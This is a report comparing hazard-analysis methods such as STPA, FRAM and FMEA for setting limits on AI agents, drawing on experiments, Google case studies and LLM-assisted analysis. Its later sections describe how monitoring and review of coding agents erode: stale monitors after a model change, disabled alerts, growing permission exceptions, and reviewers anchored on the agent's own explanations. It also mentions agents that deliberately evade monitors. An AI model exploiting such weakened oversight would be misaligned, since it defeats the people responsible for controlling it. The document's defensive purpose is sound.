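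Only 12 of the broken links were between tasks, so EAST-BL is at least as much about who informs whom as about tasks. Stanton and Harvey offer it as an alternative to SHERPA and similar methods, which they criticise for examining individual tasks and technologies instead of the whole system. They show the benefit of this wider view with their finding that measures reducing the risk to the jet increased the risk to the frigate.

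For the calendar agent, an analyst could break the link between moving a meeting and telling the attendees, and find that Bob would turn up at the wrong time. The leaked medical appointment would be harder to find this way, because the harm comes from information that does get through.

Dallat, Salmon and Goode (2018) introduced the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), a method for finding both risks in tasks and "emergent" risks, which arise when risks in different parts of a system interact. Suppose the calendar agent sometimes puts the wrong time in a notice, and the user has stopped checking its notices because they are usually right. Either risk might do little damage alone, but when both occur, Bob goes to a meeting at the wrong time.

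Net-HARMS is probably the better example of a method based on task breakdown, although it also searches for emergent risks, which SHERPA does not require. STPA can involve dividing up tasks too. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* describes an STPA of a robot that helps people get dressed. Because a user could do so many different things, the analysis divides the job into segments before looking for unsafe user behaviour in each one. Comparing STPA with either alternative is therefore only a rough test of control structures against task breakdowns.

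### STPA against the two rivals

Hulme, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Systems thinking-based risk assessment methods applied to sports performance*, applied STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS to elite women's road cycling. They looked for anything that could stop a team from performing at its best, so the "losses" were sporting ones. All three methods gave useful results, but they identified different numbers and types of risks.

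This is good evidence that the choice of method affects what an analyst notices. It can't show which list is best, because a longer list may only split the same risks more finely. For example, an analyst could list "Bob gets the wrong time" as one risk, or list a late email, a bounced email and a typing error as three.

A later experiment, reported in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), came closer to measuring quality. Participants applied the same three methods on two occasions. Reliability meant how closely a person's second analysis matched the first, and validity meant how closely an analysis matched an outside standard. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and none of the differences between the methods was statistically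 significant.

This experiment is the closest to a direct test of the report's question, and it found no advantage in validity for STPA. That doesn't prove the methods are equally good, since an experiment can miss a modest difference. But it weakens any argument based on the number of risks STPA lists. If most of the extra risks had been in the standard and missed by the other methods, STPA should have scored higher on validity too.

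STPA did better in McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. They compared STPA, EAST-BL, Net-HARMS and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine to cause trouble. The system was a hypothetical workplace with hazardous manual work. They scored each analysis against a benchmark, using two rates:

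hit rate = H / (H + M)

false alarm rate = FA / (FA + CR)

H is the number of hits, meaning risks that appear in both the analysis and the benchmark. M is the number of misses, which appear only in the benchmark, and FA is the number of false alarms, which appear only in the analysis. CR is the number of correct rejections, meaning possible risks that appear in neither. If the benchmark has 50 risks and an analyst finds 30 of them, the hit rate is 0.6.

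STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the best overall score. However, McCormack and colleagues had four analysts, each of whom used one method, so the results could have looked the same if the STPA analyst happened to be the most thorough. One analyst's success with STPA is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well other analysts would do with it.

### What a benchmark can miss

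A "false alarm" in these studies is a risk that the benchmark doesn't include, so it may still be real. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared participants' Net-HARMS analyses with an expert analysis that two of the researchers had prepared. Subject matter experts then reviewed the participants' false alarms and judged that some might be credible risks.

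Individual participants did poorly in that study, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the analyses. Simple arithmetic shows why pooling can help so much. If each analyst finds half of the risks on a benchmark, and what one finds has no bearing on what the others find, three analysts together will find

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

or about 88 percent of them. Real analysts tend to overlook some of the same things, so the gain would usually be smaller.

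Pooling also combines everyone's mistakes. If a deployer merges three lists of unsafe actions and turns every entry into a limit, the agent could easily end up hardly able to do anything. Someone has to review the merged list carefully enough to keep the surprising entries that turn out to be right.

### How far analysts agree with one another

A method that gives sharp limits in one analyst's hands and different limits in another's would be hard to rely on. The most detailed evidence about this comes from accident investigation. Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 people with jobs related to safety or human factors analyse the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, when an automated Volvo operated by Uber hit her. They used three methods:

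- **STAMP-CAST** places the causes of an accident on a control structure and classifies each as a failure of control or feedback.
- **AcciNet** places the causes on a network of tasks and classifies them with its own scheme.
- **AcciMap** places the causes at different levels of the system, and the analyst draws the relationships between them.

STAMP-CAST uses the same theory of accidents and the same control structure as STPA, but it explains accidents that have already happened, whereas STPA has to anticipate them. The experiment therefore tests a method related to STPA, on a task where the outcome is already known.

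The participants also had a lot of help. After training and a practice analysis of a ferry disaster, they received a list of causes, a control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms, and a network of 19 tasks, so they didn't have to produce any of these themselves. They had an hour for each method and repeated the exercise four weeks later.

To compare two people, the researchers treated one person's analysis as a prediction of the other's. A choice that both had made counted as a hit. If two analysts each placed 17 causes on the 14 mechanisms and agreed on ten of those placements, the hit rate would be 10/17, or 0.59.

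The false alarm rate in the same example is only 0.03, even though the two analysts disagree about seven causes. Each cause has 14 possible places, so the analysts agree on many places where it doesn't belong, and these count as correct rejections. The researchers acknowledge that this kept false alarm rates low for every method, so the hit rates are more informative.

| | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet | AcciMap |
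|---|---|---|---|
| Causes supplied | 17 | 35 | 37 |
| Agreement between analysts (median hit rate) | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Agreement with one's own earlier analysis (mean hit rate) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Different analysts agreed more when they used the control structure than when they used the task network. The gap appeared both when they placed the causes (0.61 against 0.49) and when they classified them (0.56 against 0.44). It also remained in a measure that takes all four counts into account, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

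MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

The median agreement score between analysts was 0.49 for STAMP-CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Hulme and colleagues suggest that STAMP-CAST's control structure represents the system well and that its list of control and feedback failures is simple.

The gap could have other explanations. With STAMP-CAST, people had half as many causes to place and fewer places to put them. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because random placement would produce a match about 7 percent of the time with 14 places and 5 percent with 19. But the shorter list may also have been easier to sort because fewer causes could plausibly go in several places.

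The comparison between analysts also used only ten of the 30 participants, chosen because they had more experience. Comparing each of the ten with the other nine gave 90 comparisons per method. The statistical tests treated these as 90 independent observations, but one unusual analyst affects 18 of them, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

When people repeated their own analyses, the advantage disappeared. Agreement was about 0.55 for all three methods, well below the 0.80 that the researchers considered acceptable. People changed nearly half of their answers within a month, even though they were given the causes and the diagram. For someone setting an agent's authority, this inconsistency is more worrying than any ranking of the methods. The researchers expect that agreement would have been even lower if participants had drawn their own control structures, as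 a deployer has to.

Hulme and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison with a similar result, in which Goncalves Filho and colleagues (2019) used four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Analysts who used STAMP-CAST agreed on 65 percent of the causes, while those who used AcciMap agreed on 38 percent. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 percent, so a team that switched methods could produce an almost entirely different account of the disaster. Four analyses of one accident are too few for firm conclusions, but an overlap that small is a reason to try a second method where a mistake could cause serious harm.

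### Wins over failure-based methods

The clearest experimental evidence in STPA's favor comes from comparing it with two older methods that look for failures, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. FMEA starts with the ways each part of a system could fail and works forward to the consequences.

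In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart use all three methods. Most were master's students, and they had worked with embedded software but had little experience of safety analysis. The three groups of seven each analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each system. The students had two hours of training and up to two hours of work for each analysis, and each group finished with a common list of software safety requirements.

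| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements (mean) | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered (mean) | 70% | 63% | 40% |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. STPA took longer, and students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

Every group used every method once, and every method was applied to every system, so a strong group or an easy system couldn't help only one method. But there were only three group reports per method, so one very good or very bad report could have changed a method's average a good deal.

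Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of the correct answers that somebody found. Here it was the number of requirements from one method divided by the number from all three, which is why the percentages add up to 100. A group could therefore raise its score by writing more requirements, whether or not they were any good. The second measure is better because it rewards variety. However, the researchers sorted requirements into types partly with a list of control flaws from Leveson's book, which may well favor STPA because Leveson designed it.

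In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. The two methods gave similar results, and neither was clearly better.

One reason may be the version of FMEA they used. Software often does the wrong thing without failing in the usual sense, so their version counted incorrect behaviour, such as "false brake activation", as a failure mode. They also considered timing, communication between components and security breaches, which brought FMEA much closer to STPA in scope. Another possible reason is that Sulaman worked on both analyses, so ideas from the first could have carried over to the second. The study shows that experienced people can get much of what STPA offers from a well-adapted older method, but it can't show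 how often they would.

*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, a paper on autonomous ships, mentions several other comparisons with varying conclusions. It reports that two studies judged STPA the method that could cover the most important hazards of autonomous ships. Bensaci and colleagues studied groups of mobile robots and found STPA superior to bowtie analysis, which draws an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, but still recommended using both. Sun and colleagues analysed automatic car brakes with STPA, FMEA, FRAM and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which looks for deviations from a design. They found advantages and disadvantages in all four.

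Even if STPA clearly outperformed fault trees and FMEA, that wouldn't show that a control structure is better than a task breakdown. In their usual form, fault trees and FMEA look for things that break, whereas STPA and SHERPA, which uses a task breakdown, also cover steps that someone omits or mistimes. If STPA finds more of these omissions and timing errors than FMEA in an experiment, the advantage may come only from examining behaviour, which a task analysis also does.

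### Measuring a limit

All of these studies score lists of risks, causes or requirements, but a good list doesn't guarantee the good limits a deployer needs. One analyst could find 40 ways the calendar agent might cause harm and write 40 constraints, 30 of which no program can check. Another could find ten and write ten constraints that software can enforce exactly. The first analyst would score higher under any method that counts risks, although the second may have done more to limit the agent.

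A direct test would have to apply the limits that each method produces. Several teams could receive a description of the same agent, with half of them using STPA and half using a task breakdown with plans and SHERPA. Each team would write rules limiting the agent, and a program would apply them to a set of harmful and harmless tool calls prepared by the researchers. The teams shouldn't see these calls before writing their rules, or they could write rules to fit them.

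Suppose there are 100 calls, of which 20 are harmful, and two teams get these results:

| | Harmful calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 18 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 0.90 | 0.375 |
| Team B | 15 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 0.75 | 0.025 |

Team B's rules separate harmful calls from harmless ones much better, with a Matthews correlation of 0.77 against 0.42 for Team A's. But they let five harmful calls through, while Team A's let through two. A deployer might reasonably choose Team A's rules and accept the interruptions if the harmful calls are leaks of medical details, but Team B's rules would be much more convenient if they are double bookings that the user can fix in seconds.

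The prepared cases would also have to include some in which the agent must act. Rules that blocked every call would catch every harmful one, but they would also stop the agent from telling Bob that his meeting had moved.

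## Completeness, cost and upkeep of an analysis

A team that has written ten constraints for the calendar agent can't tell from the list whether an eleventh is missing. STPA helps reveal gaps in only part of the analysis. Once the control actions are listed, the analyst checks each one for four types of unsafe control action, and a missed check leaves an empty cell in the table. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* rejects empty cells. But its language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely, because nobody has a complete list of what can matter to people or who can direct whom.

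An STPA is complete only relative to the diagram and losses it starts from. If the analyst forgets that the user's assistant can also move meetings, the table has no row for the assistant, and so no blank cell to show the omission. A filled cell can also mislead, because the analyst may have thought of one hazardous context and missed another.

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), a presentation by Google staff, overstates the method's completeness when it describes the output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". Leveson asked in a talk whether anyone can assure safety at all, and *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post about the talk, covers that part under the heading "All we can do is find problems".

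Analysts can check the diagram against records that others keep for other purposes. The account settings may show a permission that matches no arrow, or the log of tool calls may contain an action nobody listed. Missing losses are harder to find in records because they depend on what people care about, so someone has to ask the attendees as well as the user. A second analyst is also worth the expense, because people often disagree even when they work from the same diagram.

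### How quickly the tables grow

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate the size of an analysis for a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Each action has four types of unsafe control action, and each of those has four classes of loss scenario:

20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions

80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios

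The work grows in proportion to the number of control actions, because each action adds 16 scenarios, although this growth has been called potentially exponential. The number of contexts does grow exponentially, doubling with each yes/no variable, and so does the number of combinations of actions by several controllers.

Real analyses don't follow the formula closely, because some cells stay empty and some scenarios have several causes. Carlucci and colleagues had seven control actions and found 22 unsafe control actions, where the formula gives 28. They found about 250 scenarios, although four per unsafe control action would give only 88. At the same rate, 20 control actions would produce more than 700 scenarios, compared with 320 under the formula. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each scenario would need about 119 hours instead of 53.

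The easiest way to shrink an analysis is to give the agent fewer powers. If the calendar agent can move meetings, change descriptions, announce moves and send other messages, the formula gives 64 scenarios. Removing the power to change descriptions, which it hardly needs, eliminates 16 of them.

Choosing the right level of detail also saves work, but it takes skill. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says that a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, though the software may have millions of lines of code. An analyst who draws too many boxes gets an unmanageable table, while drawing too few may hide important decisions inside a single box.

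### What Google spent and what it found

Google first used STPA in 2020. In a pilot that Mylius describes from a Google report, two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to the report, finding the same defects at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is an impressive result for two people, but the judgement was made in hindsight. It is easier to tell which of several hundred scenarios matters after an outage than before one.

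A later article by Google describes one outage in detail. A program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and cut the quotas of those that seemed to have too much. In 2021, the usage figure it received for a critical service was far too low, and it scheduled a cut to match. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that somebody could object, but no one was told it was pending. When it took effect, it caused a significant outage.

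The program had worked as designed. Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into the rule for adjusting quotas but understood the incoming figures less well, and they report finding the same neglect of feedback in many systems. According to the article, each analysis took engineer-weeks, and the analyses found hundreds of scenarios across some of Google's most complex systems. The case also applies directly to AI agents, because a waiting period before a risky action protects nobody unless a person knows that the action is pending.

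In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes a program for putting road closures on Google Maps. Reviewers had approved the design, but Google had not yet built it. The program would compare each new file of closures with the previous file and send only the differences to the map. If one of those updates failed, the next comparison would find no difference, so the program would never retry it. Drivers could then follow directions into a street closed for a parade.

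The developers gave Klein an hour and a half, found three gaps and asked for another session. Five engineers spent a total of about 27 hours, including the time to correct the design document, and found seven design flaws. Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaws after launch would have taken months.

They had analysed only about 20 percent of the control structure. Klein says that Google's teams rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first 20 percent. His team ranks the problems by how many ways each can arise and, above all, by how much it would cost to prevent. Stopping early seems sensible when the aim is to improve a design, but it is risky when setting an agent's authority, because most of the agent's actions would have no conditions attached. A deployer who wants to stop at 20 percent should withhold the actions that have not been analysed.

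Google has also tried a less time-consuming version of STPA on an organisation instead of software. Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, analysed a team that selects training materials about generative AI. Two facilitators and the program's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or around 50 hours of work in total. Ram and Holthaus describe the result as accurate but "not exhaustive". It led them to seek stronger support from senior leaders and to improve the status updates those leaders received.

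All these accounts come from people who promote STPA inside Google, and none compares STPA with an ordinary design review of the same length. The road closure case comes closest because an earlier review had missed the flaws, but nobody knows what another 27 hours of ordinary review would have found.

The hours also leave out the effort of learning the method. Holthaus reports that when Google offered a three-day workshop, registration filled within days but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't try STPA on their own systems afterward. An earlier workshop had taught only how to draw control structures. Its seven participants brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice.

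### A project that used the words but not the method

In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, a presentation at MIT, Thomas and Young (2026) report a much worse outcome. A government had funded a multi-year effort to apply STPA to a high-stakes information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project wasn't producing what its sponsors expected. Auditors interviewed the people involved, examined their diagrams and tables, and scored the work against the SAE standard.

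| Score | Meaning | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| – | Not applicable | 2 |

The project earned 12 of 204 possible points. Its team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the activities the standard requires. Thomas and Young name three main causes: the team had no experienced facilitator, no formal training in STPA, and no plan for who would take part, when to hold reviews and how to check quality.

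The scores may be too harsh, because a multi-year project may well have started before the standard came out in 2025. Thomas also helped to develop STPA, so he has a reason to blame the team rather than the method. His explanation is convincing in this case, because a team that had left 57 items untouched had hardly tested the method. But the audit doesn't show that the project would have succeeded with a facilitator and a plan.

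Thomas and Young cite a US Air Force team that trained its members, worked with a facilitator and finished an analysis in about one to two weeks, before an AI-flown aircraft's flight test. A genuine analysis can therefore be short, and years of funding don't guarantee one. A deployer who buys an STPA from a consultant could check it by picking a few constraints at random and asking to see the unsafe action, hazard and loss behind each.

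### Language models as analysts

A language model can draft 320 scenarios in minutes, so judging which ones are credible becomes the slow part. The 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues are now mostly of historical interest because they used an early version of ChatGPT. The researchers used it to apply STPA to emergency braking in cars and to a system that manages electricity demand, then compared the results with published expert analyses. They also compared three ways of working with the model, ranging from a single request that named the system and STPA to a repeated exchange.

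ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone, but experts could do better with it than without it when they interacted with it more frequently. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant, but also more cautious and less comprehensive. Giving the model a more detailed description of the system made no statistically significant difference. The tests ended with the unsafe control actions, so they don't show how well the model handles loss scenarios.

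Raeisdanaei and colleagues have people write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. GPT-4o then receives these lists and a picture of the structure, and proposes 50 unsafe control actions or scenarios per request. An engineer removes those that don't fit the system and adds any that are missing. Earlier studies that the paper cites found that about half of a model's output, or less, was correct.

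The paper reports high accuracy, but its test case came from the *STPA Handbook*, which has been public since 2018, so the published answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The paper's main measure is the share of the model's entries that an engineer accepts, which doesn't account for omissions. If the engineer accepts 45 entries out of 50, the score is 90 percent whether the system has 50 unsafe control actions or 150.

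In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, researchers applied STPA to their own hazard analysis tool because such a tool can itself cause harm, for instance by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. They derived 29 principles, of which 21 govern what the tool writes (for example, constraints must be measurable) and eight govern the software around the model (for example, every call must be logged). Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording and missing links. If errors remain, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

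The researchers then had models analyse the tool's design and counted how many of the principles appeared in the results.

| Models | Principles for the analysis | Principles for the surrounding software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| A weaker pair | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

Stronger models clearly helped, but the count comes from a program that searches for certain wording, so it shows only whether the analysis mentioned a topic, not whether it was correct. In a separate test on 20 adversarial prompts, adding the 21 principles to the instructions raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect.

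In an early test, the tool seemed to find every hazard specific to AI tools once its instructions were strong enough. This effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings, and the version with no such instructions found more of these hazards than any other. This is a good reason to run a model's analysis more than once before relying on it.

Two models' analyses are hard to compare because the models can describe the same thing in different words. The tool's first method matched entries by label and showed total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words worked better but still missed many pairs that meant the same thing. Matching by meaning raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points. A deployer who counts the differences between two lists will therefore greatly overestimate how much the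 models disagree.

Current models are probably most useful for suggesting contexts that a person has overlooked. A reviewer can reject a bad suggestion in a few minutes, provided they are still reading carefully after hundreds of them. Defining the losses needs more human attention. A model can propose that a leaked medical appointment counts as a loss, but the person whose appointment it is should decide. Someone who knows the real system also has to check the control structure, because a model working from a wrong diagram can fill every cell with sensible entries for the wrong system.

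### Keeping the analysis current

Suppose the deployer lets the calendar agent read replies to its emails to find out whether Bob is free at three. This closes a gap in the feedback from attendees. It also lets anyone who can email the user send text to the agent, and it gives the agent access to an inbox of private information that it could leak. The existing entries on double booking may still be correct, but those on leaks need to be reviewed.

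The links between entries make an analysis easier to update. Mylius argues that a control structure shows more clearly than a written description or the team's memory which control actions a change affects. Raeisdanaei and colleagues store each loss, hazard and unsafe control action as a linked object in program code. Engineers can then keep a history of every change to the analysis and link each piece of software to the responsibility it carries out. If the deployer replaces that software, the link shows which responsibility the new version has to take over.

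Reopening the analysis after a change works when somebody notices the change. But permissions can also grow through many small exceptions, none of which seems important enough to justify reopening it.

### How working controls weaken

Carlucci and colleagues looked for gradual changes of this kind with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which studies ordinary variations. They divided the use of a coding agent into six functions. Developers set tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers and automatic tests decide what to accept, and monitors check the agent's sessions afterwards. The other two functions supply the computing infrastructure and set the policies. The analyst traces how each function's output affects the others, then asks what happens if several outputs are at the poor end of their acceptable range at once.

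The policy function affects all four working functions. Over several months, staff might grant a few permission exceptions, switch off an alert that has never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent submits more code. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue with false alarms, so they weaken control together.

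Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If three independent checks each miss 5 percent of harmful changes, all three miss

0.05³ = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. If each check slips until it misses 20 percent, the figure becomes

0.2³ = 0.008

or one in 125. Each check is four times worse, but the system is 64 times worse. The real figure could be higher still, because checks that weaken for the same reasons may start to miss the same things.

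STPA can miss hazards that build up in small steps because it examines control actions one at a time. Removing an alert that has been silent for a year isn't obviously hazardous, nor is granting one more exception. Carlucci and colleagues' STPA listed the dangerous end state, in which safeguards no longer match what the model can do, but had no entry for reaching it gradually.

However, their diagram is partly at fault. Its three controllers had no control action for setting alert thresholds or review rules, so the table had nowhere to record a mistake in either. An analyst who added the policy team could write "the policy team doesn't add reviewers when there is more code than the current ones can review", which is an ordinary withheld action. STPA can represent gradual drift once someone has thought of it. FRAM makes analysts more likely to think of it, because they consider combinations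 of acceptable behaviour from the start.

The FRAM analysis found three other patterns. When a company installs a new model, its monitors are still set up for the old one, so a gap in monitoring can appear suddenly. As the agent contributes more code, tests and documentation, reviewers come to judge its later work by its own habits. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code tend to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. The calendar agent's user could make the same mistake after reading "three o'clock suits everyone".

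All four patterns are hypotheses. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. They also had to set aside FRAM's assumption that technology behaves consistently, which doesn't hold for AI agents. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The researchers dropped two other patterns, one because existing safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality control.

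A company could test for drift by tracking a few numbers. Carlucci and colleagues suggest the share of activity that monitors cover, the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. For the calendar agent, the deployer could record how long the user takes to approve a proposal. If the typical time falls from 30 seconds to two, the approval step probably no longer protects anyone.

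### When to analyse again

Few changes require a full new analysis. The table below lists the changes that should prompt a review of an AI agent's analysis and, for each, the earliest part to review.

| Change | Why it matters | Where to start again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version | It may make different decisions, act faster or behave in ways the monitors don't recognise | Loss scenarios and monitor settings |
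| A new tool or wider permission | The agent gains control actions or feedback | Control structure |
| The loss of a tool or permission | Other people may depend on an action the agent can no longer take | Control structure, then withheld actions |
| Another agent, or a file or inbox that two agents share | The agents can conflict or influence each other | Control structure |
| A new supervisor or approval rule | Authority may overlap or lapse | Control structure |
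| New users, data or purposes | Different people have different things to lose | Losses and hazards |
| An accident, a near miss or a logged action that matches no arrow | The analysis contained a wrong assumption | The assumption and everything linked to it |
| A tracked number passes its limit | A safeguard may have weakened | Scenarios that rely on that safeguard |

The last row works only if the deployer sets the limits in advance, because a slow decline rarely looks urgent on any one day. The deployer still needs regular reviews to cover whatever the numbers don't measure. Twice a year might be enough for a calendar agent with three tools, but a coding agent whose permissions change every week needs reviews far more often.

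The agent also needs limits while the new analysis is under way. For the first few weeks after replacing the calendar agent's model, a deployer could require the new one to ask before moving any meeting, even if the old one had authority to move routine meetings alone. If the change adds a tool, the simplest rule is to leave it switched off until someone has analyzed its unsafe control actions.
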